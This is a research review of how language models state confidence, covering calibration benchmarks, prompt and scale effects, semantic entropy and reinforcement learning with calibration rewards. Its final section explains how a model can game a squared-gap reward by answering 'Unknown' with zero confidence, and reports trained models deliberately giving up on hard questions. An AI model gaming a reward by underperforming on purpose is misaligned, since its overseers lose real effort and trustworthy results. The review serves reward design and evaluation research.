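*AbstentionBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, used many kinds of unanswerable question to test whether more reasoning helps a model notice that it lacks an answer. As ffrench-Constant and colleagues summarise it, training models to reason could make them worse at abstaining and lead to confident hallucinations.

Results from autumn 2026 suggest that this is avoidable. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on AA-Omniscience even at its highest reasoning setting, with Carbon second. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also at their highest settings, guessed wrongly on half or more of the questions they did not answer correctly. The tests also differ, because AA-Omniscience asks for published facts, whereas an unanswerable question may have no answer to look up. A model could learn to decline obscure questions about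 case law and still try to answer a question with a false premise.

Reasoning may affect stated confidence differently from how it affects abstention. ConfidenceBench ran GPT-5 at three effort settings and found Brier scores of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Going from low to standard effort appears to have helped, but the evidence is weak because each setting had only three runs and the standard deviation at low effort was 0.016.

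### Fifteen models on ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, from July 2026, tests stated confidence directly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions by hand, 50 of each of four types, and kept them private so that developers couldn't train on them:

- Spatial questions describe a physical scene. In one, somebody puts a marble into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table, and the model has to say where the marble is.
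- Mathematics questions require several exact steps, so that one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Word-lookup questions ask for a word at a particular place in a well-known book.
- "Unknowable" questions ask about things like the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on a certain day.

Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. The instructions defined 25 as a random guess among the four options. A human volunteer answered the same questions once, with internet access and one minute per question.

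The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had stated its own overall accuracy as its confidence every time, like the flat 75.8% in the report with 95 claims.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with flat confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
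| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two best models have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right more often, so it would have scored fairly well even if it had stated the same confidence on every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 made more errors, but its confidence better separated them from its right answers. The volunteer's confidence was the most informative in the table. It halved the Brier score that uniform confidence would have produced (lower is better), and its ECE of 0.053 was also the lowest.

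ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that two models did better than the volunteer. The margin was 0.002, and the two models' own scores varied between runs by more than that, with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.012. With a single volunteer, who could also look things up, the result says little about people in general.

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. That baseline is hard for models of middling accuracy to beat, because a random guesser is usually wrong, and a forecaster can score fairly well by giving low probabilities to things that seldom happen. A model that is right two-thirds of the time and says so on every question scores about 0.22. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, worse than the baseline, but its confidence was still informative, since it would have scored 0.220 by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.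 By the same comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was no more informative than a constant.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than it would have by stating the same probability for every question. Nearly all its probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, so in effect it used two labels, UNKNOWN and HIGH. It was most overconfident on the spatial and word-lookup questions. It was one of Google's most recent models in the test, but models from the previous generation did better.

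On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence, as a model with no information should, but they were right much more often. Perhaps some of the wrong options were less plausible than the researchers intended, although the volunteer got only 28% right. This underconfidence does little harm to a reader deciding what to check.

Some low scores are also partly due to the marking rules. Models from OpenAI and Google's 2.5 series refused some word-lookup questions, mostly because they would not reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers recorded each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, so almost a fifth of the data behind its respectable score of 0.133 came from this rule.

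### Newer and smaller models

ConfidenceBench tested an older generation of models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon at the top of its general index, and none of them is among the 15 models in ConfidenceBench. Anthropic has followed Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI has moved from GPT-5 to the GPT-6 series, and Google from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to Gemini 4. Google's improvement was large, with Gemini 4 Argon scoring 53 on the general index at release, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

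ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that larger models usually had lower Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, which gives some reason to expect better results from the newer models. Flash-Lite is a reason not to assume it. Anyone who relies on the labels of a current model would do better to check a sample of them than to carry over its predecessor's score.

Small open models can be much further off. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. A Brier score can't be lower than the square of that average gap, so a 60-point gap means a score of at least 0.36, about the same as Flash-Lite's, and a 78-point gap means at least 0.61. The result is consistent with the behaviour of the four-billion-parameter Gemma model, which reported near-maximum confidence on almost every trivia question. A reader learns almost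 nothing from a HIGH label given by a model like that, and a user who runs a small model on a laptop shouldn't expect it to behave like Claude Opus 4.6.

### Opposite rankings for the same two models

Both benchmarks tested Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 at high effort. On AA-Omniscience in 2025, GPT-5 was slightly more accurate than Claude Opus 4.1, at 39% against 36%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Its net score works out to about −10, while Claude Opus 4.1 led the table with 4.8. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 scored 0.121 and Claude Opus 4.1 only 0.191.

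One explanation is that the tests measure different behaviors. GPT-5 usually answered when it could have abstained, but it often gave a suitable probability when prompted for one. It might have given low confidence for its wrong answers on AA-Omniscience if the prompt had required a probability. The questions differ too. Half of ConfidenceBench is mathematics and spatial puzzles, and a model's confidence may match its accuracy better on calculations than on obscure facts. Two models are also too few to establish a pattern.

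An analyst who asks for a memo without labels relies on the model to leave out figures it doesn't have, so how often it guesses matters most to her. If she asks for a label on every figure, she can tolerate guesses as long as the model labels them LOW.

### Short questions and imperfect answer keys

Jackson and colleagues chose questions that were difficult for leading models, so Claude Fable 5.1's 24% is not an estimate of how often it is wrong in everyday use. The top-scoring model also varies by subject. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on law and software, GPT-5.1 on business, and Grok 4 on health and science.

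A blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time, but a blind guess at a growth rate is nearly always wrong. A model that has learned to assign 25% confidence to its blind guesses would therefore be far too confident about a growth rate in the G7 memo. Neither benchmark includes claims like the agent's inference about two browser tabs, where the evidence is in a log file and several explanations may fit.

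Answer keys also contain mistakes. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised ambiguous or erroneous questions, removed others that had become too easy and added new ones. Net scores fell by 2 points on average. Because the firm made these changes together, the fall doesn't show how much the faulty questions had affected scores.

Errors in the answer key distort the results of cautious models most. Argon is marked wrong on about 2 questions in 100. If the key were wrong on one question in 100 and Argon answered that one correctly, half of its apparent errors would be errors in the key. For Fable 5.1, the same fault would account for only one of 22 errors. A handful of bad questions can also distort calibration results at the top of the scale, by making well-founded 99% confidence look excessive.

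Marking also adds some noise. Jackson and colleagues told the marking model to count "100.2 million" as correct when the key says 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the key says 28. They also told it to count "1.5" as incorrect when the key gives a software version as 1.5.0, though many programmers would accept the shorter form. Marking this strictly can count a nearly right answer as a hallucination, but such cases may be rare, because the researchers chose the marking model that agreed best with human markers.

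A more important rule for confidence labels is that AA-Omniscience's marking model must count a hedged guess as not attempted. In one example from the instructions, a model says that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been either of two philosophers, one of whom is the right answer. This reply scores zero, the same as a bare "I don't know", even though a reader who could check the two names would find them useful and a labelled report could include them as a LOW claim.

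## Controlled experiments on how confidence is asked for

The analyst with the G7 memo could ask a chatbot how likely Italy's growth rate is to be right, how likely it is to be wrong, or whether its confidence label should be HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW. The figure is the same each time, so the replies should agree. Researchers test whether they do by keeping a model's answer fixed and changing only the question about it.

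### Ninety-nine trivia questions

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions. Each model gave a short answer and the probability that it was right. In a second request, the researchers supplied that answer and asked for the probability again. They also asked each question three more times from scratch and counted how many of the new answers matched the first. They dropped one question about the origin of French fries, whose answer is disputed, leaving 99.

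The last row of the table is calculated from each model's accuracy, for comparison.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, DeepSeek | AUROC, Sonnet | Brier score, DeepSeek | Brier score, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Stated afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| Agreement among three further answers | 0.765 | 0.790 | 0.057 | 0.148 |
| Average of agreement and confidence stated with the answer | 0.973 | 0.926 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
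| Overall accuracy, stated every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.074 |

Asking for a probability along with the answer worked well for both models. Asking afterwards worked slightly better for Sonnet by AUROC, but it made DeepSeek's stated confidence far too low, averaging 78% when 91% of its answers were right. Agreement was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and averaging it with stated confidence didn't reliably help.

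These scores depend on very few mistakes, nine by DeepSeek and eight by Sonnet. If DeepSeek had made a tenth mistake and stated higher confidence in it than in any of its right answers, its AUROC would have dropped from 0.956 to about 0.86. The gap between stated confidence and agreement is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

Meyer and colleagues then asked about the same 99 answers in two more ways. One prompt paraphrased the second request, and the other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. Confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. If a user had treated 80% as the cut-off for accepting an answer, the new wording would have changed the decision on four to nine answers, about as many as each model got wrong.

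Part of this movement may be random for Sonnet. The service did not let the researchers turn off randomness in the model's replies, and they do not report rerunning the original wording as a control.

Mistakes in the answer key also affected the results. The researchers read every answer that the automatic marking had counted as wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. For example, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct. Because the models made so few real errors, three or four such cases change the results considerably.

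### One hundred claims about people

Confidence labels usually go on claims in text longer than a trivia answer, so Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give its confidence in each claim. Sonnet checked the claims against Wikipedia without seeing the confidence and marked 20 claims as contradicted. The researchers checked those 20 by hand and upheld only five. Of the other 95 claims, 83 were supported and Wikipedia didn't settle 12.

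Mean confidence was 0.919 for supported claims and 0.830 for contradicted ones. The gap was small, but supported claims usually had higher confidence than contradicted ones (AUROC 0.884). One of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 0.90, so it would have received a HIGH label in the report with 95 claims.

Five false claims are too few to estimate the gap. If DeepSeek had given one of them 40% instead of 85%, the gap would have doubled. The 12 unsettled claims could also matter, because a model may be more likely to guess about details that Wikipedia leaves out. The audit does show that a model can attach a number to every claim and still give a false one high confidence.

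### Changing the prompt, and changing the answer

Kim and Kang, who showed how much the token score of a fixed answer depends on the text before it, also tested whether this affects comparisons between token scores and stated confidence. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 settings. When they measured the token score after the bare question, the two kinds of confidence differed in ECE by 0.304 on average. Measuring it after the original prompt instead changed that difference by 0.287. In eight of the 20 settings, the switch reversed which kind of confidence had the better ECE.

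Most of the shift in AUROC came from an instruction that did not mention confidence. When the prompt told the model to give only a short guess, the AUROC of stated confidence went from about 0.15 above that of the token score to 0.02 below it. Adding the request for a probability widened the gap only slightly, to 0.06. Developers who choose a cut-off under one prompt should therefore retest it whenever they edit the prompt, even if the edit seems unrelated to confidence.

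In another experiment, Kim and Kang supplied the answer themselves and had the model write only the probability. Many trivia answers have several accepted forms, such as "USA" and "United States". Replacing one correct form with the one the question set treats as standard raised stated confidence by 11 points. The standard form was also much closer to what the models wrote themselves.

Replacing a right answer with a plausible wrong one had less effect. The models rated right answers only 6 points higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of pairs they rated the wrong answer higher. They gave absurd answers, taken from unrelated questions, 18% on average. The models could recognise an answer of the wrong kind, but they were poor at telling right answers from plausible wrong ones. This suggests that asking a model to rate the "0.7%" in the G7 memo may reveal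 little more than that 0.7% is a reasonable growth rate.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found the same weakness more widely. They tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models with three measures:

- Robustness is high if confidence stays the same when the instructions change in wording but not in meaning.
- Stability is high if it stays the same when the answer changes in wording but not in meaning.
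- Sensitivity is high if it changes when the answer means something else.

Each measure has a maximum of 1. On a set of science questions, stated confidence scored an average of 0.99 for robustness, 1.00 for stability and 0.03 for sensitivity. On questions about less popular subjects, the averages were 0.98, 0.98 and 0.07. A model that gives 95% confidence for every answer would score high on robustness and stability, so high scores on those two are reassuring only if sensitivity is also high.

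Robustness near 1 does not necessarily contradict the 4% to 9% of decisions that changed in the trivia experiment. Xia and colleagues made gentler changes, such as "provide an answer to the question" in place of "answer the question", and did not reverse the scale. An average can also stay near 1 when a few answers cross a cut-off.

A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows how confidence can score well without depending on the answer. They gave each imaginary question a difficulty, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and set confidence to the chance of a right answer at that difficulty. Every answer to a question, right or wrong, got the same confidence. This confidence still had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, because easy questions got high confidence and mostly right answers. A reader couldn't use such a score to decide which of two conflicting growth rates to believe.

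### Numbers, labels and the option to pass

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models on the same questions in three formats. In the first, the model gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In the second, it chose one of five labels, from CERTAIN to NO_IDEA. In the third, it could answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, none for a pass and minus two for an error.

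If all three formats measured the same thing, they would rank the questions in roughly the same order. The researchers had set a minimum correlation of 0.60 in advance, but they found correlations of only 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing.

This is partly because the models gave 90 or more in 87% of their numerical replies, and nearly identical numbers can't rank answers. But the models' choices also conflicted with their stated confidence. Under that marking scheme, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, yet the models declined to answer 27% of the questions where they had stated at least 90% confidence. The one model without post-training used almost only the two most extreme labels.

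These models have at most seven billion parameters, so the correlations probably exaggerate the problem for leading models. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared numbers and labels in four stronger models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and rated its confidence in each answer, using both a ten-step scale of labels and a scale from 0 to 100. Neither format was clearly better. The labels had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65 and the numbers 0.51 to 0.68, while the token probabilities of the options had 0.62 to 0.80. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 gave 100 to more than 98% of its answers, so its numbers were useless there.

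Kumaran then gave each model its own answer back and had it choose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence in both formats predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, in nearly every combination of model and question set. Token probabilities did not consistently predict one better than the other. After he statistically removed the overlap between stated confidence and token probabilities, what was left of stated confidence still predicted the choice, but its predictions of correctness were close to chance. On this evidence, "90% sure" describes how willing a model is to give an answer at least as much as how likely the answer is to be true. Kumaran found the same pattern in four reasoning models.

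Sonnet's AUROC of 0.937 on trivia is far above anything in this experiment, but both the models and the questions were different. Sonnet answered 92% of its questions correctly, while Kumaran's models answered between 29% and 65% correctly. It may be easier to identify a few wrong answers among mostly correct ones than to tell right answers from wrong ones when all the questions are hard.

### Coarse and fine scales

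Models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 use very little of the scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and none used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did.

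The researchers then changed the scale and measured how much of the available information about right and wrong answers the ratings captured. A score of 1 means the ratings captured all of it.

| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 0–10 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0–50 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

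The 0–20 scale did best for every model Dai and Wang tested, and 0–5 did worst. The advantage of 0–20 over 0–100 was modest, at 0.03 for GPT-5.2, but it held when they changed the wording of that model's prompt and the randomness of its replies.

Some of the coarse scale's disadvantage may come from the measure, which sorts ratings into high and not high at 90% or 95% of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, only a 5 can count as high, while on a scale from 0 to 20, both 19 and 20 are above 90%. A model that uses 4 and 5 carefully would get no credit for distinguishing 4 from lower ratings.

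Unusual ranges made the ratings worse. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models kept giving numbers near the top instead of using the whole range, and GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.92 to 0.69. With a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies were well outside the permitted range, and more than half were still multiples of five. Removing the lower half of the scale is therefore unlikely to give users more varied confidence ratings.

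### Few direct tests of HIGH, MEDIUM and LOW

The experiments with five and ten labels used labels similar to those users ask for, but few experiments have tested HIGH, MEDIUM and LOW directly. The result for the 0–5 scale may not apply to them, because that scale defined only its two ends, while each label can have a written rule, such as "read in an authoritative source that covers this version". None of these experiments compared labels that have such rules with labels that don't.

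Researchers who do use the words often convert them to numbers by convention. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) counts "low" as 0.3, "medium" as 0.5, "high" as 0.7 and "very high" as 1.0. Using these values for the report with 95 claims would raise its ECE from zero to 0.15 and make the labels look underconfident, even though the labels and claims were the same. AUROC depends only on the order of the labels, so it is safer to compare across studies that assign different numbers to the same word.

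A fair test also needs a reliable answer key, which can be hard to find for subjects other than trivia. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) had seven models classify laboratory tests from their written descriptions and compared the results with existing annotations. Two databases disagreed on 24 of the 236 tests that both had classified. The models did worst on eight tests in rare categories, but for seven of these, the more carefully reviewed database disagreed with the annotation used as the answer key.

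### Hedging words

Models also express doubt without a scale, through phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely that". A model might use "perhaps" differently from most people but consistently, so a regular user could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for such consistency in 13 models, using 11 sets of questions.

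They collected sentences in which a model had used a given phrase, asked the model the same questions again several times, and recorded how often the new replies contradicted the sentence. If 20% did, they counted the model's confidence in that sentence as 80%. They took the average over all sentences with the phrase as the phrase's meaning for that model and subject.

The averages worked fairly well on new questions of the same kind, with typical errors of 8 to 16 percentage points. On a different set of questions, the errors rose to between 12 and 29 points, and GPT-5's rose from 11 to 26. A user who learned from history questions how much to trust GPT-5's "probably" could badly misjudge the same word in an answer about medicine.

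Different phrases also had similar averages, so choosing "perhaps" over "probably" conveyed little. Most models ranked their phrases in roughly the same order across subjects, but largely because unhedged sentences ranked highest. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it did not fall for every model. A hedge is therefore a reason to check a claim, but the choice of hedge is a weak guide to how urgently the claim needs checking.

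The study measured whether phrases match a model's consistency, which is different from whether its answers are true. How people interpret the phrases is a separate question.

### Printed probabilities and the probabilities of phrases

A developer with access to token probabilities can list the possible conclusions and compute how likely the model is to write each one, instead of asking it for a confidence number. The probabilities of different wordings of the same conclusion have to be added together. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads a patient's record and assigns a probability of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". After a harmless change to the prompt, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The more likely phrase has changed, but the total probability of an urgent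 conclusion is 0.60 both times.

Dixon compared this approach with printed probabilities on 200 short market reports. The model had to decide whether each report pointed to rising, falling or mixed appetite for risk, or gave too little information to tell. The most probable conclusion matched a manually checked answer for 88.5% of reports with phrase probabilities and 81.5% with printed ones. Phrase probabilities also had a better Brier score. With 200 reports, the true advantage in accuracy could be anywhere from 1 to 13 percentage points.

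In separate experiments with two small OpenAI models, most paraphrases of the prompt made little difference. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions had a larger effect, and results then stayed within Dixon's limit for "equivalent" in only 71% of cases for one model and 81% for the other. The raw spread of probability over phrases did not correlate with the real uncertainty in cases where Dixon knew it exactly. A correlation of 0.74 appeared only after he calibrated the probabilities on cases with known answers. The method therefore requires a fixed list of conclusions, access to token probabilities and a set of solved examples, which a reader of a chatbot's memo seldom has.

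### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Anyone can ask a question several times. Researchers often summarise the spread of the answers with semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and then measures how evenly they fall into the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose ten requests for Italy's growth rate produce 0.7% six times, 0.9% three times and 1.2% once. The entropy is about 0.90. It would be zero if all ten agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed. "Grew by 0.7%" and "expanded 0.7%" belong to one group, so a change of wording alone does not count as doubt.

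*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) explains that this kind of method works when a model makes up an answer because it has nothing to go on. The model will probably make up a different answer next time, so the entropy will be high. The method fails when training has taught the model something false, because the model will repeat the falsehood and the entropy will be as low as for a well-known fact.

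*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls the second kind a self-consistent error, which requires that the model's main answer be wrong and that 15 further answers all mean the same thing. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), semantic entropy detected other errors with an AUROC of 0.88 but self-consistent ones with an AUROC of only 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The score falls below 0.5 because these errors have zero entropy by definition, so they tie with right answers that never vary and are rated safer than right answers that sometimes do. If 92% of right answers never varied, the AUROC would be exactly 0.46.

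In the trivia experiment, DeepSeek made nine errors and Sonnet made eight. All three further answers repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Sonnet's. The repeated mistakes included a false claim about a boxer and another about where ambulances originated.

More reasoning may not solve this. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that it makes a model's errors more consistent, so repeated sampling would catch fewer of them. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of a set of difficult science questions in every replication, even though the prompts varied. The questions were multiple choice, and the answers shifted when the researchers rearranged the options, so some of the agreement reflected a preference for a position such as C rather than a misconception. Shuffling the options before each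 attempt would expose that preference. A few of the questions also seemed ambiguous or wrongly marked.

Agreement is still useful for weaker models. On 842 questions that Ghosh and colleagues could score in every way, agreement among ten answers had twice the resolution of the models' own labels and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. The labels had a better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, mainly because, after statistical correction, they stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%, much like the flat 75.8% in the report with 95 claims.

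Several differences could explain why agreement beat stated confidence there and lost on the trivia questions. Three extra answers allow only four possible scores, so most answers tie. Meyer and colleagues also compared the text of the answers rather than their meaning, so they may have missed some that agreed in different words. The small Qwen models were wrong about most questions and stated their confidence badly, while Sonnet and DeepSeek made few errors and repeated many of them when asked again. If a capable model gives the same growth rate for Italy five times, that should therefore do little to raise a LOW label.

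### Suggestibility on unfamiliar claims

A model that knows little about a subject may also accept any claim a user makes about it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) tested this with Qwen3-8B. For each question, the model produced ten claims, made up of its own answer and competing ones, and the researchers asked it about each claim separately. They took the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as its confidence in each claim, then added up the ten figures, adjusting for claims that overlapped.

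At most one of several incompatible claims can be true, so the model's total confidence in them should not exceed 1. The total often exceeded 1, and it tended to be higher for questions the model had answered wrongly. It was also above 1 for a substantial share of the questions the model had answered correctly. The researchers suggest that some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, which would fit their view that models accept claims more readily when uncertain.

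This makes a single follow-up question risky. Suppose the analyst asks whether Italy grew by 0.7% and the model says it is 90% sure. If she asks about 0.9% and 1.2% in separate conversations and gets 90% each time, the total is 270%. Dividing each figure by the total leaves 33% for 0.7%, which is LOW, and even that assumes the true rate is one of the three. If the model instead gives 90%, 5% and 5%, the total is 100%, so the first figure stays at 90% and has more support than a single answer would give it. The model could still be consistently wrong, so she would need to check the official release to be sure.

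## Training experiments: teaching models to report confidence

Changing the prompt or the confidence scale helps little when a model rates most of its answers 95 or 100. Ordinary post-training often makes a model's confidence less reliable, so developers also have reason to change what it rewards.

GPT-4 is the usual example of a model whose calibration worsened in post-training. OpenAI's 2023 technical report showed that the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and that the match was worse after post-training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites that report as evidence that standard reinforcement learning worsens calibration, and measures the effect in a reasoning model.

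Reasoning training usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

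The trained model's ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate. Its Brier score was also 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with the same error rate that always reported 100% confidence would get the same three scores. Calibration on HotpotQA improved only because the model got more answers right.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern after training Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.34 to 0.32 on mathematics but rose from 0.47 to 0.52 on general reasoning. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always increase measured calibration error, because extra accuracy can hide overconfidence on the subject a model has practised.

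*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a common family of training methods makes calibration worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes models that become excessively confident in wrong answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that rewarding correctness does not produce calibration, so developers have to train for it.

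### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence c between 0 and 1. It then receives

reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The term after the minus sign is the Brier penalty for a single answer. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one at 90% costs 0.81, but at 10% it costs only 0.01.

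Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The model's choice of c affects only the last term, which is zero when c = p. The average reward is therefore highest, at p², when the model reports the true probability. Because p² grows with p, the model also gets more reward on average by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model reports 60% and 0.27 if it reports 90%. If the model can find an answer with a 90% chance, reporting 90% gives an average reward of 0.81.

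The table compares RLCR on HotpotQA with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a more compute-intensive alternative, in which a second model learns to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| The same, with a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
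| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. Much of that improvement comes from the model no longer reporting 100% confidence. A model with 62.1% accuracy that reported 62.1% confidence every time would have a Brier score of about 0.235, not far from RLCR's 0.21. The confidence scores also separate right answers from wrong ones, though only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69.

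When Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems instead, accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with the ordinary reward. ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the ordinary reward.

They also tested whether the written analysis of uncertainty improved calibration, and found that the reward mattered far more. Asking the ordinarily trained model for such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, and its replies were less than half as long as when it included one.

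### How a model can game the reward

A reward of −(c − y)² alone, where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, encourages honest confidence but not correct answers. For any given answer, the model still does best by reporting its true probability of being right, p. Its expected reward is then −p(1 − p), which is below zero unless the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. The model can therefore avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence.

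The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt at questions of different difficulty. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 in every row.

| Reward | 30% chance of being right | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gap alone | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| RLCR | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| RLCR with the penalty doubled | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |

If the score is only the squared-gap penalty, giving up scores better than an honest attempt in all three cases. If RLCR's penalty is doubled, giving up scores better on any question the model has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. RLCR's penalty is the largest that avoids this problem, because multiplying it by anything above 1 makes giving up the better choice on some hard questions.

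In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on four sets of mathematics and reading questions under different rewards. When the reward depended only on the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the correctness of its answer, accuracy never exceeded 0.03% at any level of difficulty, compared with up to 95% on the easiest problems under the ordinary reward. In some runs with rewards that could be gamed, the model replied "Unknown" with zero confidence.

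Compared with the ordinary reward, doubling the penalty lowered accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing sources from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 43% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. This fits the prediction that the model would sacrifice hard questions first. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one mathematics set but barely changed on another, even for hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time, so training does not always teach the model to sacrifice hard questions.

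"Unknown" with zero confidence is a good reply when the model can't answer a question. Rewarding that reply does harm when the model could have answered correctly.

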